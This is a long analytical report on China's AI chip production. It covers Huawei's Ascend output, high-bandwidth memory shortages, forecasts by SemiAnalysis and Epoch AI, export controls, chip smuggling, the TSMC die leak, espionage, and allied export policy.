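Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, takes two dies and eight stacks. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks before the American ban took full effect at the end of 2024. About 7 million of them went in the last month, after Washington had announced the ban. Samsung's stacks were enough for

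11.4 million / 8 ≈ 1.4 million

processors. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million stacks, or 1.6 million processors. Huawei also had about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million. Its foreign dies and foreign memory were therefore almost evenly matched. But SMIC could add more dies, while no Chinese company could yet add much memory.

Even the lowest estimate of SMIC's advanced output, 20,000 wafers a month, leaves room for Huawei's newest chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each with two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If only 40% of them work, Huawei needs

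2.14 million / (140 × 0.4) ≈ 38,000 wafers a year,

or about 3,200 a month. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips compete for the rest, so SMIC's capacity can be scarce for the industry as a whole while memory is the tighter limit for Huawei.

### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM. The memory maker etches vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper, so that power and data can pass between layers. It glues each wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, and cuts it into dies. Then it stacks eight or more dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

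One bad layer or joint can ruin a whole stack. CXMT gets a yield of only 20 to 30% on HBM3E, the generation before the newest, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If those figures describe eight-layer stacks in which every layer has to work, the share of layers that survive is

0.25^(1/8) ≈ 0.84 at CXMT and 0.70^(1/8) ≈ 0.96 at SK Hynix.

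CXMT would then have to cut its losses from about 16% per layer to 4%. This calculation is simplified, since some faults affect a whole stack at once, but it explains how a company can be good at making ordinary DRAM and still have to discard most of its HBM.

CXMT planned to begin limited HBM3E production by the end of 2026 despite these losses, because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai. XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production.

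CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly. It earned a gross margin of almost 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026, so each wafer it moves to HBM means giving up a very profitable wafer of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis still expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

Export controls could slow that expansion, but they have gaps. According to Epoch AI, Lam Research needs a licence to sell CXMT the machines that etch the vertical holes, but Tokyo Electron does not. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and that older bonding machines can do the stacking more slowly but at little extra cost.

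### What SemiAnalysis got right and wrong

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026. They estimated that it would make 805,000 AI processors in 2025 and then run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected CXMT to supply about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could produce more than 5 million if it had memory for every die that SMIC could make.

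Huawei's AI processor shipments instead rose to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). That already exceeded the forecast for the whole year.

Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 suggests what went wrong with the forecast:

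| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The biggest difference is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's request. Prefill needs a lot of computing but less memory traffic. Huawei describes the chip's memory as a low-cost kind of HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the memory's speed, and from what may be a photograph of the chip, that it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

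The stockpile also lasted longer than they expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of processors fail in packaging. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would then have used about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million. Those are enough for

2.8 million × 0.8 / 8 = 280,000

more 910Cs. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000, but Epoch calls that estimate highly speculative, because it rests on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

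The forecast was therefore more accurate for Chinese HBM than for Huawei's total, though Chinese HBM may even fall short of the forecast. At four stacks per chip, the 240,000 units in the table need at least 960,000 stacks from companies that were not yet producing in volume in November. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the 950DT was still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin around the end of the year or early 2027 (母, 2026, *华为开创AI时代计算架构*). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would also have to ship about 930,000 processors in the second half of the year, 60% more than in the first. Its total for 2026 could easily be a few hundred thousand below 1.5 million.

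Prices support the view that memory is the main constraint. Huawei raised its indicated price for the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. Epoch AI had assumed a 950DT price of $20,000, at which the chip would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it provides about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

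### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Epoch AI compares the two companies by converting every chip into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, so it counts as

1,000 / 1,979 ≈ 0.51

of an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million processors come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million, so Huawei's share is 3.8%. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges it would reach only 6%.

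McGuire had reached similar shares in December 2025 with different production figures:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's processors | Nvidia's processors | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |

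McGuire estimated Huawei's 2025 AI chip output at 400,000 in the median case and 800,000 in the aggressive one. Epoch and SemiAnalysis both put the real figure at about 800,000, so McGuire's median case was too low. The conclusion still holds because Nvidia's lead is so large that doubling Huawei's output barely reduces it.

These shares describe performance on paper. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that a 910C does about 60% as much work as an H100, while its specifications suggest nearly 80%. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time waiting for data. Chinese AI companies now have a strong reason to help improve that software, which could narrow the gap even without progress in chipmaking.

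The Ascend 950 is about a third weaker than the 910C on paper. McGuire took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips. Epoch AI says Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres to improve yield. Both explanations could be true, since a foundry with fewer defects would have less need for small dies.

Huawei plans to double its chips' computing power with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970. The 970, due in late 2028, would roughly match Nvidia's B200 from late 2024, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei has since moved the 960 up by three quarters, to early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). This does not change the comparison with the B200, because the 970 is still due in 2028.

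Releasing the 960 earlier may not add much to total computing power either. It is meant to have twice the computing power and memory of a 950. If memory is the limit, the same supply of HBM would make half as many 960s as 950s, so total computing power would stay the same.

More Chinese memory will help, but Nvidia's chips are improving at the same time. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 it would have only 11 times as much HBM but get 9 times as much from each gigabyte. The overall gap goes from

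73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 to 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supply would raise that share to only 11% and cost more than $40 billion.

### Huawei's answer is larger clusters

Huawei accepts that its chips will be worse. In his keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said that mainland China would lag in chipmaking processes for a "relatively long time", and that Huawei would make up for it by linking more chips together. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 processors across 160 cabinets, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 in one cabinet.

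Fast links matter because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. According to Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), conventional clusters lose more than 40% of training time to communication. In Huawei's simulations, a cluster of 100,000 chips built from large pods used 2.75 times as much of its theoretical computing power as one built differently. Huawei has not published comparable results from real training runs.

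Larger systems also have drawbacks. They use more power and have more parts that can fail. All 72 processors in Nvidia's cabinet can communicate at full speed at once, but Huawei cannot provide that for 8,192, so data going to a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's design suits models that split their work among many small "experts", because the messages between them are tiny. It considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but finds too little evidence to conclude that they make up for its weaker chips.

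Huawei's own comparison shows how many chips the strategy needs. Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system, which has 72 processors. Each Nvidia processor would therefore match

(8,192 / 72) / 6.7 ≈ 17

of Huawei's.

Better clusters get more work out of Huawei's chips but don't increase the number it has. Huawei (2026) says a cluster of 256,000 processors is being set up and tested. Its chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train very large models over the next two years, and considers clusters of roughly that size suitable. Six such clusters would need more than 1.5 million processors, about as many as Huawei will make in 2026. When a journalist asked how Huawei would persuade Chinese laboratories to train on its chips, Xu replied that the question was how many chips Huawei could supply.

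### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips do. In December 2026, machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

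If Chinese laboratories had only Huawei's chips, we would expect a longer lag. McGuire reports that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Suppose Chinese laboratories had a twenty-fifth of the Americans' computing power and used it in the same way. They could then train models of the size that American laboratories trained

ln 25 / ln 4.2 ≈ 2.2 years

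earlier. The actual gap is far smaller, partly because Chinese laboratories use foreign chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, more than Huawei, even though its shipments had fallen by 44%. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse to license certain AI chips for China, and began to judge applications case by case. Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in data centres abroad.

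Foreign chips are only part of the explanation. A laboratory can concentrate its best hardware on one large training run, and good researchers can achieve more with less computing power. McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in data, research talent and algorithms. The comparison also covers only models that the public can use. Xu pointed out that the leading American laboratories have more computing power, and that perhaps only they know how far they have progressed.

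The size of the gap between US and Chinese AI models is therefore poor evidence of how well China can make chips. If a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the model's quality reflects the skill of the company's engineers but not what SMIC or CXMT can manufacture.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the rental route. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), suppliers need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about

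1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of a modern training cluster. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among linked sites. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the US government presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese use. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content.

The requirement applies to shipments and transfers of chips, so it should have less effect on chips already installed abroad. Its effect on Chinese models may take a year or more to appear. If the gap grows in 2027 and 2028, that will suggest foreign chips had been making up for the shortage at home. If the gap stays at three months while the requirement is working, computing power probably matters less to the quality of the best models than McGuire thinks.

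The shortage already limits how widely China can use and sell AI. A laboratory may need only one large cluster to train a good model, but it needs many more chips to run experiments and serve hundreds of millions of people. Xu said Huawei was far from meeting demand at home, had no plans for a general expansion abroad, and had supplied only very small numbers of chips to a few countries. Without enough chips, China cannot offer other countries much of an alternative to American data centres.

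American chip sales could reduce China's shortfall faster than Chinese factories can. McGuire calculated that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power in one year than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so such a sale would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

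### What a few years' delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose, for illustration, that China would make cutting-edge chips in volume by 2032 under today's controls and by 2037 under tighter controls on chipmaking machines. The extra five years matter most if AI gives the leading country a lasting military or economic advantage during that time.

If that happens in 2029, the tighter machine controls will come too late to make much difference, because China will be short of chips either way. Controls on memory, finished chips and rented computing would matter more, since they reduce what Chinese laboratories can use now. People who expect very fast progress therefore have less reason to support machine controls than they may think. If it happens in 2034, the machine controls could be decisive. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy over several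 decades, as electricity did, China will have its own chips for most of that time, and the main lasting effect of the controls may be on which companies sell the chips.

The delay also matters more if an early lead grows. This could happen if AI systems do much of the work of AI research, because a country with 25 times the computing power could run far more of them and improve them faster. If other laboratories can reproduce each advance within months, the lead in quality stays small. Even then, the country with more chips can run more copies of a similar model, which could matter a great deal in science, cyber operations or business.

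How much the shortfall matters also depends on whether the concern is China's position relative to the United States or what China can do at all. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but half to four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. If a dangerous capability needs about as much computing power as American companies have today, the controls might delay it in China by four or five years, or less if better algorithms reduce the amount it needs. China could then have that capability in the early 2030s even if the United States kept its lead throughout.

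## How restricted goods and know-how reach China

Most of the foreign chipmaking equipment in China arrived legally, and Chinese fabs rushed to buy a good deal of it before new controls took effect. Front companies and smuggling matter more for finished AI chips. Know-how reaches China through engineers who change employers and, to an unknown extent, through espionage. A few experienced engineers can matter more than a large shipment of smuggled processors, because the engineers can train others and the processors are useful for only a few years.

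### Buying ahead of the rules

The best figures on legal sales come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The five largest toolmakers gave the committee their sales data. In 2024, customers in China spent $38 billion on these companies' machines and services, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the companies' revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. At the 2022 level, spending would have been

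38 / 1.66 ≈ $23 billion.

The extra $15 billion was not all stockpiling, because Chinese fabs were also adding capacity for older chips.

ASML's sales rose most sharply. The table shows China's share of the lithography machines ASML sold, by number.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

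China's share of ASML's 2024 revenue was lower, at 36%, because the EUV machines it cannot buy cost far more. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that the committee found the same share at Applied Materials and up to 44% at Tokyo Electron, so China was also buying equipment other than lithography machines.

The 70% figure comes from ASML's data and supports the earlier estimate that China bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024. Some of those machines may have gone to foreign-owned fabs in China.

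Judging by their orders, Chinese fabs appear to have bought lithography machines before export rules could block the sales. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's NXT:2050i and 2100i, Chinese orders for them fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of ASML's sales then dropped to 19% by the first quarter of 2026, according to *USA* (2026) from the Hungarian news site Qubit. Qubit attributes the drop to tighter restrictions, but fabs that had stocked up would have bought less anyway.

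American companies also kept selling to SMIC with official permission after the US added it to the Entity List in 2020. Two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 149 of them, or 57%, and denied 27. The House Select Committee on the CCP thinks these licences were very likely not for the most advanced equipment, so they are better evidence of how lenient the policy was than of how SMIC reached 7 nm.

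### Sister companies and substitutes

When the US puts one Chinese chipmaker on a restriction list, a related company can often order the same machines. Lam Research's sales show how large this effect may be. Between 2023 and 2024, its revenue from Chinese companies already on a list fell by about $900 million. But its revenue from all the companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, because sales to those not yet listed more than made up for the loss.

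Three of these later additions, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, have close links to Huawei, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Each was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024, but Washington did not list them until December 2024. The Shenzhen state investor that owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu was also funding machines to replace the foreign ones these fabs were buying. It owns SiCarrier, whose subsidiary built the immersion scanner SMIC began testing in 2025.

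Listing a company reduces sales to it by firms that have to obey the list. The three American toolmakers' combined revenue from companies already restricted at the time of sale fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. But in 2024 ASML earned $2.98 billion from such companies and Tokyo Electron earned $1.23 billion, mostly from sales that did not need American permission.

The committee did not look for illegal sales and does not accuse any toolmaker of making them. Its figures are strong evidence of who bought the machines, because they come from the sellers, but weaker evidence of how the machines were used afterwards. A scanner sold to a fab for older chips may still be making older chips, but sales data cannot show whether it has been moved.

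### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The largest known leak of advanced chips came from TSMC, which thought it was supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC made nearly 3 million dies to a design Sophgo had ordered, and they probably ended up with Huawei, according to South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. The estimate comes from Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND. Government officials had earlier told CSIS that the number was more than 2 million. heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Sophgo denies any involvement and says it gave TSMC evidence to support its denial.

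There is good physical evidence that Huawei obtained dies made by TSMC. In October 2025 TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors and concluded that TSMC had made the dies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that TSMC had by then stopped the shipments and begun an internal investigation.

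SMIC would have needed months to make that many. About 80 dies of this size, 665 square millimetres, fit on a wafer. At a yield of 40%, that leaves 32 good ones, so 2.9 million would take

2,900,000 / 32 ≈ 91,000 wafers,

or about four and a half months of SMIC's entire advanced output at 20,000 wafers a month. At a yield of 20%, it would take nine months. The leak gave Huawei a large head start, but it taught SMIC nothing about making such dies itself.

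### Smuggled processors

Chinese buyers also obtain finished Nvidia processors illegally. The blog post *Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of China's computing capacity. Huawei's whole output for 2026 comes to about 880,000, so several years of smuggling may have brought in between a third of and nearly twice what Huawei produces in one year.

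The authorities have caught only part of this trade. In October 2026 they arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). If each processor and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would be

300,000,000 / 40,000 = 7,500

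processors, less than 3% of even Epoch's low estimate. Later that month Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electrical components, as reported in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

Between the start of the second Trump administration and November 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 people in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives these figures in an update on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company whose case shows how slowly such investigations can move. Investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The criminal investigation was still open 17 months later.

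### Machines and parts

Illegal sales of chipmaking machines appear to be much smaller than legal ones. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for shipping ion implanters worth $126 million to China without a licence in 2021 and 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The illegal shipments were worth 9% of the about $1.4 billion of equipment that the customer, SMIC, had legally bought from the company between 2016 and September 2020.

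Applied Materials had begun building the machines in the United States and finished them in South Korea, reasoning that this made them foreign products. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* explains that the bureau rejected this reasoning because nearly all the parts had come from the United States. The decision closes an easy way around the rules, but a toolmaker that actually moves its production and suppliers abroad may still fall outside them.

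The penalty was twice the value of the sale, the most the law allows. Germany's Bosch got off more lightly in June, agreeing to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to Huawei, as Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reports. Suppose a seller keeps 40% of the price as profit. A fine of twice the price makes an illegal sale a bad bet if the chance of getting caught is above

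0.4 / 2 = 20%.

If the fine were half the price, the chance of being fined would have to be above 80% to deter a sale. Large companies also worry about their reputations, and managers about their jobs, but fines that small are a weak deterrent.

The most serious allegation is that one of ASML's EUV machines has reached China. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised this concern with ASML in June 2026. ASML says it knows the location of all 340 machines it has built, including 26 that are out of service, and that none is in China. It monitors the machines online and says that only it can transport them. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that Lutnick has made no evidence public and that many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole machine was transferred.

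Leaks of parts are more plausible. Some experts told the magazine that components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, and the team behind the Shenzhen EUV prototype used parts from older ASML machines. The size of this trade is hard to estimate because parts pass through several owners and most parts also have ordinary uses. Its value to China probably depends less on how many parts arrive than on whether they include one that was holding up a project.

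### Recruitment and espionage

China also seeks the knowledge behind the machines. Dutch military intelligence reported in 2024 that Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch semiconductor industry (South China Morning Post's *Chinese spies targeted Dutch industries*). A 2026 study for a network funded by the Dutch foreign ministry rates that industry at very high risk of Chinese interference, citing years of espionage against ASML and the chipmaker NXP (Tom's Hardware's *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*). A Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Global Times (2025) calls such claims baseless and credits China's progress mainly to its own innovation and international collaboration.

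Recruitment is often legal, which makes it harder to stop. ASML told The Economist that it cannot control where former employees work, though it has won some lawsuits over stolen secrets. European rules also limit how far the company can track engineers after they leave, according to Dir.bg's *Бивши инженери на ASML тайно са изградили в Китай прототип на EUV-литограф*.

Court cases are a poor guide to how much chip technology China has stolen. Two of the most prominent recent convictions in the chip industry did not involve China. In one, a former TSMC engineer got ten years in prison for passing secrets about its 2 nm process to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company. In the other, a former ASML and NXP employee got three years for sharing technical information with a contact in Russia. Nobody can reliably measure China's theft, because successful spies rarely appear in court and stolen files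 have no market price.

Stolen designs have helped a Chinese company make parts for medical equipment. In 2017 an engineer at Philips took designs for X-ray tubes used in CT scanners to a Chinese competitor, Guoli, and persuaded colleagues to join it. IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026) reports that Guoli set up a production line and still sells the tubes. But Guoli also gained people who knew how to use the designs, and an X-ray tube is far simpler than the lithography scanners used to make chips.

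### Why complex technology is hard to copy

Economists have long argued that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can copy what works without repeating the leaders' mistakes. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, by the political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2019), argues that this advantage has shrunk. According to the paper, copying is easy only if the imitator can easily acquire the skills and factories it needs and the innovator's know-how spreads quickly. Both conditions often held a century ago. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-made warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two that were faster and larger than their British counterparts.

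Modern weapons have far more parts, and the parts affect one another. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. A system with n parts has

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs of parts that could interfere with each other. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 parts and about 5 billion for 100,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do, largely through testing and failure. What they learn becomes the habits of a team and its suppliers, and much of it never appears in a blueprint. Gilli and Gilli use this to explain why Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship, while China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive cyber espionage.

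The brothers and two colleagues have since applied the argument to EUV lithography. An EUV machine has roughly 700,000 parts, counting those inside its subsystems, and heat or vibration from one subsystem can disturb another. Gilli and colleagues doubt that China could learn enough from a captured machine. They are just as sceptical about blueprints and hired engineers, because no single person knows how to reproduce the whole system. Even maintaining the machines takes experience. ASML's support engineers train for nearly a year before working unsupervised, and one noticed that a machine was about to fail by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose.

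Critics have pointed out that many technologies are easier to master than a stealth fighter. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) gives cruise missiles as an example. Chipmaking tools also vary in difficulty. Chinese companies supply most of the Chinese market for resist stripping tools but very little of the market for lithography tools, as the theory would predict.

Chipmaking also differs from fighter production in two ways that help China. A Chinese scanner could still print useful chips even if it were slow and expensive to run, whereas a fighter has to beat its rivals. And a fab gets feedback from every wafer, while an air force seldom tests a fighter against its real opponents. The theory is therefore better at explaining why China has not matched ASML than at predicting whether it can build an adequate scanner.

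### One engineer at SMIC, and a country that copied

Liang Mong Song's career looks like a counterexample. He spent 17 years at TSMC and joined Samsung in 2011. Samsung brought its 14 nm process to market in 2015, slightly ahead of TSMC's equivalent. TSMC sued, and Taiwanese courts barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which was then having trouble with its 28 nm process. SMIC was making 14 nm chips in volume by late 2019 and had a working 7 nm line by July 2021.

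In a letter that became public in December 2020, Liang gave much of the credit to the more than 2,000 engineers he led at SMIC. He wrote that they had developed everything from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, work that would take most companies ten or more. SMIC also had the same kinds of machines as TSMC, and the toolmakers' staff were on hand to tune them. In Gilli and Gilli's terms, it had already cleared most of the barriers to entry. It still needed someone who knew which approaches would work, and one person can bring much of that knowledge.

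SMIC has progressed more slowly since then, and its newest process in late 2025 was still an improved 7 nm. The lack of EUV machines and the loss of American engineers in 2022 explain the slowdown at least as well as the possibility that SMIC had already used what Liang knew. The case shows that a senior recruit can save years when the new employer has the right tools, but not that recruits could do as much for a company trying to build those tools.

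From the 1960s, the Soviet Union had a national policy of copying American chips. Its electronics ministry directed engineers to reproduce them instead of developing their own designs. A 1985 CIA study found that Soviet factories regularly produced copies of Intel and Motorola processors, but about five years after the originals came out.

That lag follows from the method. A copier cannot start until the original is on sale, and by the time the copy works the leader has moved on. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a five-year lag means that the copy has

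2^(5/2) ≈ 5.7

times fewer transistors than the newest original. A chip under a microscope shows its layout but not the temperatures, gases and cleaning steps that produced it. Soviet factories therefore had to rediscover the process each time, often with poorer equipment and less pure materials.

Western export controls and a small civilian market also held the Soviet industry back. China is less isolated, and its fabs sell to the world's largest electronics industry. The Soviet case is a warning about relying on copying, but China does this less than the Soviet Union did. SMIC's engineers, for example, now use some layouts that TSMC's comparable process does not. Gilli and colleagues suggest that Western governments should tempt Chinese engineers to spend time on technologies they cannot reproduce.

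### Which leaks last

Smuggled processors, TSMC's dies and stockpiled memory give China a one-time gain. They can matter a great deal if the next few years decide the AI contest, but Huawei will need more dies once it has used up the ones it has.

Legal sales of chipmaking machines have probably added more to China's long-term capacity than the most famous illegal leak, the dies TSMC made for Huawei, because a machine keeps producing for years. At the half-speed rate used earlier for 7 nm chips, one immersion scanner could expose about 10,300 wafers a year. With 32 good dies per wafer, that is about 330,000 dies, so nine scanners could handle the lithography for as many dies in one year as TSMC made for Huawei in total. China bought about ten times that many scanners in 2024 alone, although most of them are making other chips and a fab also needs many other tools.

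Local teams develop skills by working for years alongside engineers with foreign experience, and they need equipment to practise on. Owning a machine is not enough to learn how to build the next one. Legal hiring and the toolmakers' daily support of Chinese fabs probably contribute more to these skills than stolen files do.

Stolen files are most useful to a company that can almost make the product already. A drawing of a Zeiss mirror would have been little help to a Chinese optics firm that could not polish glass accurately enough, but it could save a much more capable firm several failed attempts. As Chinese toolmakers improve, the same leak will help them more.

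## Whether the allies will stay aligned

Companies in allied countries legally sold China many of its most important chipmaking machines, so US control depends heavily on what those countries' governments will forbid. They have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and none of them is asking to change that. The dispute is over immersion DUV machines and servicing. If the MATCH Act becomes law, allied toolmakers will probably obey it, because they cannot build their machines without American technology. But their governments may then be less willing to help with future US controls.

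### What each ally holds and what it risks

| | What it could withhold | What it has at stake in China | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV scanners, most immersion scanners, servicing | About 20% of ASML's 2026 sales | Licenses exports itself; opposes the MATCH Act |
| Japan | Photoresist, coating machines, Nikon's scanners, parts for Chinese scanners | Up to 44% of Tokyo Electron's 2024 sales | Licenses exports itself; lobbies quietly |
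| Germany | Zeiss's optics, which reach China inside ASML's DUV scanners; Trumpf's lasers for EUV machines | Indirect sales through ASML; large exports of its own | Objects mainly through the EU |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory fabs | Its companies follow US rules |
| Taiwan | Foundry services | TSMC's fab in Nanjing | Restricts Huawei and SMIC itself |

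The Dutch have the most to withhold. When the Dutch government (2023) announced its own controls in March 2023, it told parliament that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, avoid unwanted strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. That last aim can support either side of today's argument over selling ASML's scanners to China. It favours a ban if China will copy the scanners anyway, and continued sales if a ban would make China copy them sooner.

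Japan has as much reason to object but has said less in public. Japanese officials and companies worry about the bill's scope and hope lobbying will remove its harshest parts, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. Japan could also slow China's work on its own immersion scanner by withholding the Japanese parts in it.

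Germany's leverage is mostly over ASML. Zeiss and Trumpf could stop production of EUV machines, but that would hurt TSMC and Intel and not affect China, which cannot buy those machines.

South Korean companies make a large part of their memory chips in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. They rely on one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines for these fabs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Because the waivers expire every year, Washington has strong leverage over both companies. But they could also gain from the MATCH Act, which exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China while restricting their Chinese rivals, CXMT and YMTC.

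Taiwan has the strongest security reason to cooperate, since China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply them. Taiwan also requires TSMC to keep its most advanced processes at home. That rule serves Taiwan's own interests, because other countries have more reason to defend an island they depend on for chips.

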